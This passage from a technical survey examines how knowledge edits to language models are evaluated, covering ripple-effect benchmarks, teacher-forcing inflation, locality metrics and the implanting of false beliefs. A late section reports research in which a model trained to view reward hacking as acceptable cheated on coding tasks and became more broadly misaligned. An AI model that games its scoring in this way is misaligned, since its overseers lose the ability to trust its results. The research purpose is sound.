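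*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests the consequences of an edit through chains of two to four facts, in which the object of each fact is the subject of the next. For example, when the British prime minister changes from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, *Who is married to the British prime minister?* needs a new answer. The benchmark has 9,218 chains with invented edits and 1,868 with real changes between 2021 and 2023. It includes only chains whose unedited facts GPT-J could recall, so that missing knowledge doesn't explain a failure. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a model passes if it answers any of them correctly.

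After MEMIT inserted the invented edits, GPT-J recalled 96.2% of the new facts but answered only 7.0% of the chain questions correctly. Before editing, it had scored 40.5% against the old answers. With ROME, it scored 7.4%. Prompting the model to write out its intermediate steps raised ROME's score to 19.9% and MEMIT's to 11.8%, so some of the inserted facts were usable once the model had stated them explicitly. *ChainEdit* (2025) tackles the problem more directly by using logical rules to propagate each edit. It describes logical generalisation as the most challenging category of ripple effect.

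If an edit replaces a fact but leaves its consequences unchanged, they can also reveal the old fact. *ThinkEval* (2025) therefore tests whether someone could still deduce the old fact from connected facts after an edit.

One edit can also change the correct answer to a question written for another. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that in a 3,000-question subset of MQuAKE, edits meant for other questions made 998 of the reference answers wrong. This happens when all the edits apply at once, as they would in a deployed model. Zhong and colleagues corrected the subset in September 2024.

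*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these benchmarks, with 311,000 entries from 25 fields of knowledge. It replaces separate criteria with one rule, applied to chains of facts sampled from Wikidata around an edited triple. If a chain contains the whole triple, the question built from it tests generality, and the edit should affect the answer. If the chain contains only part of the triple, or none of it, the question tests locality, and the answer should not change. One question can combine several difficulties, such as a reversed relation, an alias and an extra step.

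The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. IKE puts the new fact and worked examples in the prompt, SERAC and GRACE store edits outside the original weights, and ROME and AlphaEdit change selected weights.

| Method | Edited fact (%) | Generality (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| IKE | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 |
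| SERAC | 99.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 51.9 | 100.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1 | 55.1 | 98.7 |
| ROME | 75.8 | 51.4 | 95.1 |

The unedited model already answers about half of the generality questions correctly, so ROME and GRACE made essentially no improvement there. GRACE behaves much like the lookup table that Sinitsin and colleagues rejected. The two methods with the best generality have the worst locality among the editors that score above 80% on the edited fact, which suggests that they also apply edits where they shouldn't.

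UniEdit's rule is simple to apply but doesn't always give the right scope. For the question *Who lives at 10 Downing Street?*, a chain that goes straight from the address to its occupant doesn't contain the triple about the head of government. The rule would make this a locality question and penalise a model for changing its answer, even though a new prime minister usually means a new occupant.

### When nobody knows the right answer

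All three benchmarks rely on a knowledge graph and some rules to supply the correct answers after an edit. Hase and colleagues think a graph and rules are often not enough to do this. They regard editing as a case of belief revision, the problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. Philosophers have worked on this problem for decades without agreeing on a solution.

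The right conclusion to draw from a new fact depends on background beliefs. Hase and colleagues explain this with the raven paradox. *All ravens are black* is logically equivalent to *all non-black things are non-ravens*, so a green apple should count as evidence that all ravens are black, which seems absurd. How much evidence the apple provides depends on how many objects remain unobserved. If every raven seen so far is black and only one object is left, discovering that it is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. If billions are left, the apple provides almost no evidence. Two agents who disagree about the number of objects can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same fact. The same would apply to two language models that receive the same edit, so a test that ignores their earlier beliefs may mark a reasonable answer as wrong.

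Another difficulty is that an edit can be compatible with many possible worlds. To test the edit that makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots, a researcher would have to decide what probability the model should now give to *American* after *Obama's nationality is*. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one. But it isn't clear whether a world with an American Trudeau is more similar to ours than one with a Canadian Obama. Edits that only deny an existing fact often leave several possibilities open.

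Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, state the problem in formal logic. They call the existing knowledge that an edit holds fixed the deduction anchor, K^E. The edit E then has the editing boundary

B(K^E ∪ E),

which is everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together. Suppose an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo. If the anchor includes *Tokyo is in Japan*, the tower is now in Japan. If it includes *the Eiffel Tower is in France*, Tokyo is now in France. Without either fact, nothing follows about the tower's country. With both, the result is a contradiction (assuming that a place can't be in two countries), and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

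Liu and colleagues argue that existing work makes one of two mistakes. They say the SERAC paper assumes an empty anchor, so that its scope contains only paraphrases. This seems a little unfair, since that scope also includes some entailed facts. They say RippleEdits makes the other mistake, keeping every belief that doesn't directly contradict the edit.

MQuAKE seems open to the same criticism. One of its edits makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E*, and the test question is where the creator's employer has its headquarters. In the benchmark, Watt's employer is still the University of Glasgow. But someone who had created *WALL-E* might well have worked for Pixar, as the real creator did.

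Hase and colleagues also object that edits lack context. For example, *The Space Needle is in London* comes with no source, supporting evidence or surrounding conversation, so it is unclear whether someone moved the tower or the claim is false. A developer may want the model to accept every correction from its owner but doubt the same statement from an unreliable user, and the usual datasets don't distinguish between the two cases.

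Even when the context is clear, many consequences are matters of degree. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. Experts may disagree, and averaging their answers could produce a probability that none of them gave.

### A small world with exact answers

To avoid these problems, Hase and colleagues built an artificial setting in which the right answer always exists. They first generated a corpus about a hypothetical world. Its people, places and facts come from Wikidata and involve ten relations, but they fixed five dependencies by hand. For example, a person's place of education affects their occupation, and their place of birth affects their citizenship.

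To write a sentence, a program picks a subject and a relation, then samples an object. If the relation doesn't depend on anything else, the object is either the true one from Wikidata or a random distractor. Otherwise, the program samples the object according to frequencies in Wikidata, such as how common each occupation is among people who attended a particular school. The corpus also has sentences with *and*, *or*, *not*, *is true* and *is false*. It contains 100,000 true basic facts in 204 million tokens.

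They then trained a language model with 83 million parameters on this corpus alone, for about five passes, and it memorised more than 90% of the facts. Because they wrote all the training data, they knew exactly what evidence the model had seen, which removes the problem of unknown background beliefs.

The next step was to calculate what an ideal reasoner would believe given the same evidence. They used a Bayesian model that starts by treating every object as equally likely and then counts sentences:

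p(o | s, r) = (1 + n_o) / Σ (1 + n_o′),

where n_o is the number of times the corpus pairs the subject and relation with object o, and the sum runs over all the possible objects. Suppose there are only three schools, and the corpus places Arthur Green at school A eight times, at B once and at C never. The probabilities are 9/12, 2/12 and 1/12.

Some facts depend on others, as a person's occupation (the downstream fact) depends on their school (the upstream fact). For these, the Bayesian model averages over the possibilities:

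P(occupation | person) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school | person),

where the sum runs over all the possible schools. If 60% of people from school C are politicians, but only 5% of those from A and B, the probability that Green is a politician is about 0.10.

Hase and colleagues treat an edit as new evidence, weighted either as 1,000 observations or as the smallest number of observations that raises the new fact's probability to 0.95. If the edit is that Green attended school C and it counts as 1,000 observations, the probability of C rises to 1001/1012, or 0.989, and the probability that Green is a politician rises to about 0.59. These probabilities are the target for the edited language model, and calculating them requires no human judgement about which other facts should change.

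Finally, they made 5,000 test edits with rank-one LoRA, which they describe as competitive with ROME, and compared the edited language model with the Bayesian model. The table gives the results for edits that should change the most probable answer to the downstream question. Accuracy is how often the language model's answer agreed with the Bayesian model's. Error is the average absolute difference between their probabilities.

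| Question | Accuracy, before → after | Error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% → 100% | 0.20 → 0.04 |
| Downstream fact, same subject | 97% → 1% | 0.34 → 0.59 |
| Same relation, another subject | 91% → 90% | 0.21 → 0.20 |
| Downstream relation, another subject | 98% → 98% | 0.34 → 0.34 |

These edits would score very well on a conventional test, since they succeeded every time and barely affected other subjects. But the edited model almost never gave the new downstream answer that an edit implied. In one example, the researchers changed the place where Grace Stone Coates studied. Coates's most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's answer didn't change to match. Across all the edits, including those that should not change the downstream answer, accuracy on downstream facts fell from 93% to 76%.

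The model also failed to connect the new sentence with the statement that the sentence is true. On this test, its average departure from the rules of probability grew from 0.40 to 0.52. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that edited models similarly fail when a query contains a negation, and suggests that editing may exploit shortcuts without changing what the model represents about the fact.

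The 83-million-parameter model apparently never learned what words such as *not* and *or* mean, so its logical errors are weak evidence about editing. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might also do better on downstream facts. They tested only one editing method, and their Bayesian model is one choice among many. It takes the dependencies between relations as given and doesn't use evidence about Harvard graduates to update its probabilities for Yale graduates, although a sensible reasoner might. More fundamentally, the testbed gets its exact targets and avoids the problem of many possible worlds by assigning every possibility a probability in advance, which nobody can do for Obama and Trudeau.

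### Adding the missing context

Later work has mostly responded to the objection by describing edits in more detail. *EVEDIT* itself proposes replacing the single fact with an account of the event that caused it. For example, the statement that Messi has joined Inter Miami becomes a short report, from which a reader can tell what else has changed. GPT-3.5 wrote the reports and five questions for each. One of the five must have no definite answer given the report, so the correct response is *I don't know*. This is useful because most benchmarks have no way to mark a consequence as undecided.

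In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) go further and write several paragraphs about a world in which the new fact is true, partly because of the underspecification problem. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of a year might change, or something else might preserve it. Their description can specify which.

Researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 using three methods: putting the fact in the prompt, inserting it sentence by sentence with AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning the model on 40,000 synthetic documents set in a world where the fact is true. Then they asked about consequences several steps away. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should write code for a smart oven accordingly, describe different safety rules for bakeries, and estimate a different maintenance budget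 for their ovens. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous responses.

Both the prompt and the synthetic documents affected these distant answers, while AlphaEdit largely failed. Only the synthetic documents produced beliefs that usually survived direct challenges, and even those were fragile when the fact contradicted basic knowledge. The model with the altered law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so the edit's scope depended on how the question was framed. Without ordinary web text mixed into the training data and a special tag at the start of each synthetic document, the scope was also too wide, and the model brought up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions.

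Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, add a causal story to the edit. For example, an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome also explains that workers dismantled it and moved it there under a diplomatic agreement. They measured how often a model's answer states the new fact and then contradicts itself. In one experiment, they forced an unedited Qwen 2.5 model with seven billion parameters to begin its answer with the new fact. The rest of the answer contradicted the fact 95.6% of the time without the story in the prompt, and 6.6% of the time with it.

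Li and colleagues take the 95.6% as evidence that inserting isolated facts is inherently flawed. That seems too strong, since an unedited model's training still supports the old fact. In the same set of tests, the rates for models that had actually been edited were lower, at up to 47.3%. The drop to 6.6% is more informative, because it shows that a missing explanation accounts for much of the conflict.

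They also trained a model to answer as if it had read the story, without the story in the prompt. In the main experiments with invented facts, this reduced self-contradiction to between 4.4% and 11.9%, and the model answered up to 75.3% of two-step questions correctly. So richer descriptions can make edits spread further and make their scope clearer. But someone still has to write the story, and a different story about the same fact could have different consequences. For example, if the agreement had instead transferred the land under the tower to Italy, the tower would be in Italy without having been moved from Paris.

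## How is it decided that an edit has succeeded?

Even when it is clear which inputs an edit should affect, someone has to decide whether the edited model's answer to each of them is right. Researchers use four main criteria:

- Top answer: the new answer is the most probable one.
- Comparison: the new answer is more probable than the old one.
- Threshold: the loss on the new answer is below δ.
- Generated answer: the model writes its own answer, and a judge (usually another language model) accepts it.

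Suppose that after an edit, the model continues *The capital of Mauritius is* with *the* at a probability of 0.45, *Port Louis* at 0.15 and its old, wrong answer, *Curepipe*, at 0.05. The edit fails the top-answer test because *the* is more probable than *Port Louis*, but it passes the comparison because *Port Louis* is three times as probable as *Curepipe*. It fails the 20% threshold that Hewitt and colleagues set for capitals, but would pass the 5% threshold they set for chief executives. The judge's verdict depends on what the model writes after *the*. The judge would accept *the city of Port Louis* but not *the city of Curepipe*, and the three probabilities don't determine which the model will write.

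The comparison can also be stricter than the threshold. If *Port Louis* had a probability of 0.30 and *Curepipe* 0.35, the edit would pass the 20% threshold but fail the comparison.

In CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 edits, an edit succeeds if the model then gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The efficacy score is the share of edits that meet this condition. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the dataset along with ROME. All the edits insert false facts, because a model may already consider a true correction fairly likely, which makes the edit too easy.

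An edit can pass this test even if the new answer has a probability of only 0.002 and the old answer 0.001. Meng and colleagues therefore also report the average difference between the two probabilities. When they used MEND to edit GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the new answer was more probable than the old one on 65.4% of paraphrased prompts, but its average lead across all paraphrased prompts, including those where it trailed, was only 12.2 percentage points.

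The comparison also does not test the text that the model generates. An editor called KE had an efficacy score of 84.3% on GPT-2 XL, but after it changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model repeated the word *medicine* over and over. Meng and colleagues therefore added automatic measures of fluency and consistency. They also asked 15 volunteers to compare texts from models edited with ROME and with a restricted form of fine-tuning. The volunteers tended to find ROME's texts more consistent with the new fact but less fluent, a loss that the automatic measures had missed.

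### How teacher forcing hides an error

The top-answer test is hard to apply because most answers have several tokens, and there are too many possible sequences to compare all their probabilities. Evaluators therefore usually check one token at a time. Many use teacher forcing, which began as a training technique. They feed the model the question followed by the correct answer, and check at each position whether the model's most probable next token is the correct one. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that this takes a single pass through the network, whereas generating an answer takes one pass per token.

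Suppose an edit should make the model answer *Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen* when someone asks who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. The edit fails, and the model still answers *Albert Einstein*. If each name is one token, teacher forcing gives this result:

| Correct tokens supplied so far | Model's prediction | Correct token |
|---|---|---|
| None | *Albert* | *Wilhelm* |
| *Wilhelm* | *Conrad* | *Conrad* |
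| *Wilhelm Conrad* | *Röntgen* | *Röntgen* |

Two of the three predictions are correct, so the edit scores 67%. But completing Röntgen's name requires no information about the prize. If the model had to generate its own answer, it would write *Albert Einstein* and the edit would score zero.

This error occurs only when the evaluator gives partial credit. If all three tokens must be correct, teacher forcing gives the same result as letting the model generate three tokens, choosing the most probable one each time, because the model's own text matches the supplied text until its first mistake. But stopping after three tokens also hides any errors in what the model would have written next.

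A similar problem arises in training when an edit is a long passage containing many new facts. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that facts late in a passage look easier to predict, because the correct text before them makes them likely even when the model hasn't learned them. The training loss then understates how much the model still has to learn, and the edited model recalls these facts poorly without the passage.

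### From 96% to 38.5%

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such choices affect reported results. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets. They then tried to correct a model's wrong answers, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model, and marked the results as they would for any question-answering system.

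Earlier papers had reported success rates of about 96%, but six editing methods averaged 38.5% on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. FT-M (a form of fine-tuning) scored 61.1%, ROME 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2%, MEND 33.3%, WISE 21.6% and GRACE 1.2%.

Harder questions explain little of this drop. Across three models, the same QAEdit edits scored 95.6% under earlier practice and 38.9% under the new marking. On CounterFact, the score fell from 96.5% to 55.7%, and on ZsRE, another common editing dataset, it fell from 95.6% to 43.8%.

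Yang and colleagues divide an evaluation into four parts:

| Part | Earlier practice | Ordinary question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The question alone | A task instruction, then the question |
| Generation | Teacher forcing | The model continues from its own tokens |
| Truncation | At the length of the correct answer | At a natural stopping point, such as a full stop |
| Metric | Share of matching tokens | A language model judges the answer right or wrong |

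They then changed one part at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. The rows below show success rates in percent for some of their comparisons, ordered so that each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Evaluation | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier practice | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add an instruction | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
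| Drop teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Use a judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Stop naturally | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

On average, the four changes lower the score by 17, 19, 7 and 20 percentage points, but these numbers depend on the order in which the changes are made. Without an instruction, dropping teacher forcing lowers the score by only 4 points, while letting the model stop naturally lowers it by 61. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the overestimate to teacher forcing and truncation, which fits both sets of results, but the share due to each part isn't fixed.

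The choice of evaluation also changes which methods look good. Under the earlier evaluation, all five methods score above 90% and GRACE is almost perfect. Under the new one, GRACE never succeeds, and simple fine-tuning does about as well as ROME.

When the model could continue past the length of the correct answer, it often began correctly and then added repetition or errors. In one case it repeated Röntgen's full name several times. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, it gave the expected answer, *April 1st*, but then added that this "ends at noon on April 2nd". Yang and colleagues attribute most of the decline of GRACE and WISE to wrong information that follows the right answer.

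A user would be right to reject such answers, so the lower scores are the better guide for deciding whether to deploy an edited model. But these scores count both failing to learn the new answer and failing to stop after giving it. A researcher who wants to know whether a method has stored a fact needs to separate the two failures.

### Why the test has to differ from the edit

Testing a model only on the exact words used to edit it can't distinguish learning the fact from memorising the wording. In the second row of the table, GRACE's score fell from 99.8% to 41.2% when the only change was an instruction added before the same questions. Hewitt and colleagues avoid this problem with their separate evaluation set, but most other researchers only add paraphrases.

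Paraphrases reveal when a model has memorised one string, but a model can pass them all and still not use the fact anywhere else, because they prompt for the same answer in much the same way. After the edit to Pierre Curie's field, the model edited with MEND continued *Pierre Curie's expertise is* with the field of medicine. But its continuation of *Pierre Curie often collaborated with* named a physicist and described the two as having discovered the neutron. Paraphrases also keep the direction of the original statement, so they don't test the reverse. Meng and colleagues point out that even after an edit to the city where the Space Needle stands, ROME would need a second edit to change the model's answer when prompted for the iconic landmark in Seattle.

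Longer answers can reveal that an edited model still retains the old fact. Ye and colleagues describe an edited model that began its answer to a two-step question by stating the new fact, then retracted it and answered from the old one. They use a language model to score answers from 0 to 5, and this answer scored 0, although a simple text search would have found the new fact in it.

Another option is to ask in a different format. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, edited 1,000 facts into the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, then used multiple-choice questions to make the model choose between its old answer and the new one. In some versions it could also answer that it was uncertain. The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded under each criterion. RLEdit and UltraEdit are two recent methods for making many edits.

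| Model | Teacher forcing | Exact match, generated | Judge | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 37.3 |

Under teacher forcing, even the unedited model scores 45.7%, although it writes the exact answer only 18.1% of the time. Exact match and the judge, the two criteria for generated text, also give different results. The judge scores AlphaEdit higher, perhaps because exact match rejects correct answers in different words. Gu and colleagues warn that judges are expensive and sensitive to their instructions, and that they may be biased when comparing hundreds of tokens with an answer of fewer than five.

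On the multiple-choice questions, RLEdit and UltraEdit barely improve on the unedited model, and in another of the paper's comparisons they do worse than it. RLEdit would easily pass the CounterFact comparison, because the average gap between the log-probabilities of the new and old answers was 8.17, which makes the new answer roughly 3,500 times as likely as the old one. Yet the edited model chose the new answer in only 41.9% of the multiple-choice questions.

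Gu and colleagues conclude that these editors make a model imitate the target answer without changing what it has stored. This conclusion seems stronger than the evidence, because a multiple-choice question is another kind of prompt. The results do show that the edits don't carry over to multiple-choice questions, and AlphaEdit's 79.4% shows that an edited model can pass the test.

### Does the model hold the new fact?

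Slocum and colleagues designed more demanding tests for the false facts that they implanted through prompts, AlphaEdit and synthetic documents. To measure what they call belief depth, they check how widely the model applies a fact, whether the fact survives challenges, and how the model represents it internally. The facts range from plausible recent events, through subtle errors (such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane), to obvious falsehoods (such as an inverse cube law of gravity).

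The indirect tests of generality, such as the smart-oven task, can detect differences that direct questions miss. A model trained on paraphrases of one description did about as well on direct questions as a model trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect ones.

Three challenges tested whether the model would keep asserting the false fact under pressure. The first told it that its recent training included something false and that it should answer from common sense. The second asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the false fact. The third was a four-turn debate in which another language model pointed out contradictions. Such pressure is useful because direct questions can fail to detect pretence. In a control experiment, a model that had only been told to *pretend* that a false fact was true did well on direct questions, but much worse when told to scrutinise its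 own reasoning.

Another experiment used documents to implant false facts in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, then let the model reason for longer. Up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference to its answers.

Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, were used to test whether the model internally represented the implanted facts as true. A probe was trained to separate true from false statements of general knowledge, then applied to the implanted facts. An implanted fact passed if the probe classified it as true and the fact it replaced as false.

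A stricter version asks whether *any* linear probe can tell implanted falsehoods from truths. For this, they implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model, added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics to classify the one left out. Their results were broadly as follows:

| Method | Indirect use of the fact | Under challenge | Internal representation |
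|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Usually | Often abandoned | Passes the ordinary probe, fails the strict one |
| AlphaEdit | Rarely | Fails | Poor |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually survives, except for obvious falsehoods | Passes the ordinary probe; only the most plausible facts pass the strict one |

Failing the strict probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the researchers suspect that the probe used traces of this. There is also no independent measure to check these tests against. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that checking whether such training has worked takes essentially the same methods as checking whether an ordinary model has a particular belief.

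In a later experiment, Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) found a case where passing most of these tests wasn't enough. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this view when asked directly, in related tasks and when challenged. The researchers then trained it on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating.

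Models that learn to cheat in this way can start to misbehave more generally. Cheating should not have this effect on a model that has absorbed the view that cheating is acceptable, and it didn't when the researchers put that view in the prompt during training. But the model trained on the documents became more misaligned than models that had never seen them. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

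Documents that linked reward hacking to a particular style of ethical reasoning did shape later training as intended. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. They tested only one model and one training environment, and the implanted view was partly a value judgement, so it is unclear whether the result applies to ordinary facts, such as which city is a country's capital. Still, the result suggests also testing whether an edit has the expected effect on what the model learns later.

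### Criteria in 2026

Evaluation on generated answers has become common in 2026, but there is still no standard way to do it. Ikram and colleagues adopt the protocol of Yang and colleagues, with a judge and natural stopping, and leave their teacher-forced results to an appendix. After 3,000 edits from ZsRE, their own method succeeded 80.5% of the time with a question-answering instruction and 57.4% without it, while ordinary fine-tuning succeeded 46.8% and 9.9% of the time. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports teacher forcing and generation side by side but treats generation as a core metric.

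Other papers keep parts of the older practice. *HoReN* (2026) lets the model continue from its own tokens, but cuts its answer to the length of the correct one and gives credit for each matching token. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) searches a similarly short output for the new answer. It avoids probability comparisons so that one test can cover both ordinary language models and diffusion models, which don't have to generate text from left to right. *ALOE* (2026) requires an exact match on the original request and its rephrasings, and *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026) uses the efficacy, generality and specificity metrics from earlier papers.

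An edit can pass under teacher forcing but fail when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. *CRANE* (2026), which covers models that also process images, gives the example of an edit about a building. Teacher forcing counted the edit as a success, but in its own reasoning the model identified the building from the picture as UNAM, a university in Mexico, explicitly rejected the edited fact, and gave the answer that matched the picture. *CRANE* therefore counts an edit as successful only if the answer is right *and* a judge confirms that the reasoning relies on the new fact. This would catch a model that reaches the right answer for some other reason, but it may be too strict for one that has absorbed the fact so well that it answers without mentioning it.

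## How is unintended change measured?

Suppose a developer corrects a model's answer about the capital of Mauritius, then asks it 100 unrelated questions, 60 of which it answered correctly before the edit. It now gets ten of those 60 wrong and ten of the other 40 right. Its accuracy is still 60%, even though the edit changed at least 20 answers that the developer didn't ask to change.

Researchers can tell whether a model has changed by comparing its outputs with the original model's, but they have to compare both models' outputs with the correct answers to tell whether it has got worse. Papers on editing report both kinds of result as locality (or specificity), which makes them easy to confuse.

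### Comparing with the original model

The simplest measure of change is the share of predictions that stay the same on a control set of n unrelated inputs:

(1/n) Σ 1[ f_θ(x_i) = f_θ0(x_i) ].

Here f_θ(x) is the edited model's answer to x, f_θ0(x) is the original model's answer, and 1[ ] equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula for models that process images as well as text. In the example above, the score is at most 80%. The measure works on any input because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but it doesn't detect changes that leave the top answer the same.

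The KL divergence between the two models' outputs does register such changes:

(1/n) Σ KL( p_θ0(· | x_i) ‖ p_θ(· | x_i) ).

This matters most when a developer makes many edits. *KLOD* (2026) suggests that small shifts in probability among untargeted tokens may accumulate until they measurably lower locality. However, the divergence has no natural scale, so an average of 0.4 is hard to interpret.

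### Comparing with the truth

If the control inputs have known correct answers y_i, the obvious measure is the fall in accuracy:

(1/n) Σ 1[ f_θ0(x_i) = y_i ] − (1/n) Σ 1[ f_θ(x_i) = y_i ].

General benchmarks apply the same subtraction to tests of ability, such as sets of mathematics problems.

In CounterFact, Meng and colleagues included a narrower test on neighbouring facts, meaning facts about other subjects that share the edit's old answer. One of its edits changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Montesquieu's native language was also French, so *The native language of Montesquieu is* is a neighbouring prompt. The neighbourhood score is the share of such prompts on which the edited model still prefers the old answer to the new one:

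(1/n) Σ 1[ p_θ(o_old | x_i) > p_θ(o_new | x_i) ].

This test detects whether the new answer has spread to subjects for which it is wrong, but it can miss other damage. A model that now gives Spanish as Montesquieu's language would still pass if it assigned French a higher probability than English.

Edits that suppress an output need a test of whether they disrupt other contexts that call for the same words. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), which aims to stop models from reciting memorised text, includes this test.

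For hard negatives (texts close to the edit on which it shouldn't apply), Hewitt and colleagues measure the change in the loss on the true continuation:

average over H of [ −log p_θ(y | x) ] − average over H of [ −log p_θ0(y | x) ].

A positive value means that the edited model has become worse at predicting what actually comes next.

### Whether to count accidental improvements

Hewitt and colleagues compare with the truth here to avoid penalising edits that make the model better at predicting these texts. When they fine-tuned all of GPT-J's weights on the names of chief executives, with ε = 0.001, the loss on hard negatives fell by 0.46 from 10.38, which makes the right name about 1.6 times as likely on a typical example. But the hard negatives concern companies that aren't in the edit set, so the model can't have learned who runs them. It may have learned to expect an executive's name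 at that point in a paragraph. MEMIT also lowered the loss on hard negatives slightly in almost every case in the Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes. Hewitt and colleagues found this unintuitive and suggested that MEMIT might make texts resembling the edit set more likely in general, in which case their measure counts a side effect as a benefit.

The main argument for comparing with the original model is that the developer asked for only one change, so any other change is evidence that the edit reached further than intended, even if it happened to help on this test. A comparison with the truth can also miss gains and losses that cancel out, as in the example of the 100 questions.

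On the other hand, a comparison with the original model penalises changes that correct its mistakes. It also can't distinguish a harmless change of wording from real damage. The hard negatives did detect real damage in some cases. For example, after LoRA training to balance *he* and *she*, the Pythia models became noticeably worse at repeating a pronoun the text had already used for someone. Since the two comparisons can fail in opposite ways, it seems best to report both.

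### Mentioning the edit in the prompt

The result depends on the prompts, whichever comparison a researcher chooses. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* by changing CounterFact slightly. They placed the edit in front of each neighbouring prompt, so that one prompt became *The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is*. The correct continuation is still *French*. The table gives the neighbourhood scores for GPT-J.

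| Model | Original prompt | Edit placed in front |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Restricted fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

On the original prompts, MEMIT seems to have almost no side effects. When the edit is stated before each prompt, MEMIT scores 23 points below the unedited model, and ROME scores 30 points below. The unedited model also does worse on these longer prompts, probably because the word *English* has just appeared. Only the additional drop is therefore attributed to the editing methods.

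Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call this problem "loud facts". After they used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome, merely mentioning the Louvre made the model complete *Obama was born in* with *Rome*. Mentioning it also made related words such as *Vatican* more likely, which the neighbourhood score can't detect because it uses the probabilities of only two answers. They therefore added the KL divergence over all possible next tokens. For MEMIT on GPT-J, this divergence was about ten times as large when the edited fact was placed before the prompt.

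The printed divergences can't be the sums defined by the paper's formula, though. On the longer prompts, the correct answer was 0.11 more probable than the inserted one in the unedited model and 0.02 less probable after MEMIT. A shift that large implies an average divergence of at least 0.008, hundreds of times the printed value of 0.0000099. The code may have divided the sum by the vocabulary size, about 50,000 tokens, in which case the tenfold increase would still hold.

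### Reference answers that the model never gave

A locality test with reference answers can show that an edit preserved a piece of knowledge only if the model had that knowledge before the edit. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Wei Liu and colleagues asked the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE and had another language model judge whether each response was consistent with the reference answer. Only about 33% of the responses were consistent, compared with 51% for CounterFact.

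The researchers identify three faults in tests of this kind. One is that the reference answer poorly represents what the model said before the edit. The model may have disagreed with it or given the same answer in other words, such as *MIT* for *Massachusetts Institute of Technology*. Even on the ZsRE questions where the judge found the response consistent, the model produced the exact reference answer only 0.5% of the time.

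A model can also score points on a question it can't answer correctly, as it did under teacher forcing in the Röntgen example. On ZsRE, Llama predicted 40.6% of the answer tokens correctly for questions where its response was consistent with the reference and 37.6% where it was inconsistent, so the score barely indicates whether the model can answer a question correctly.

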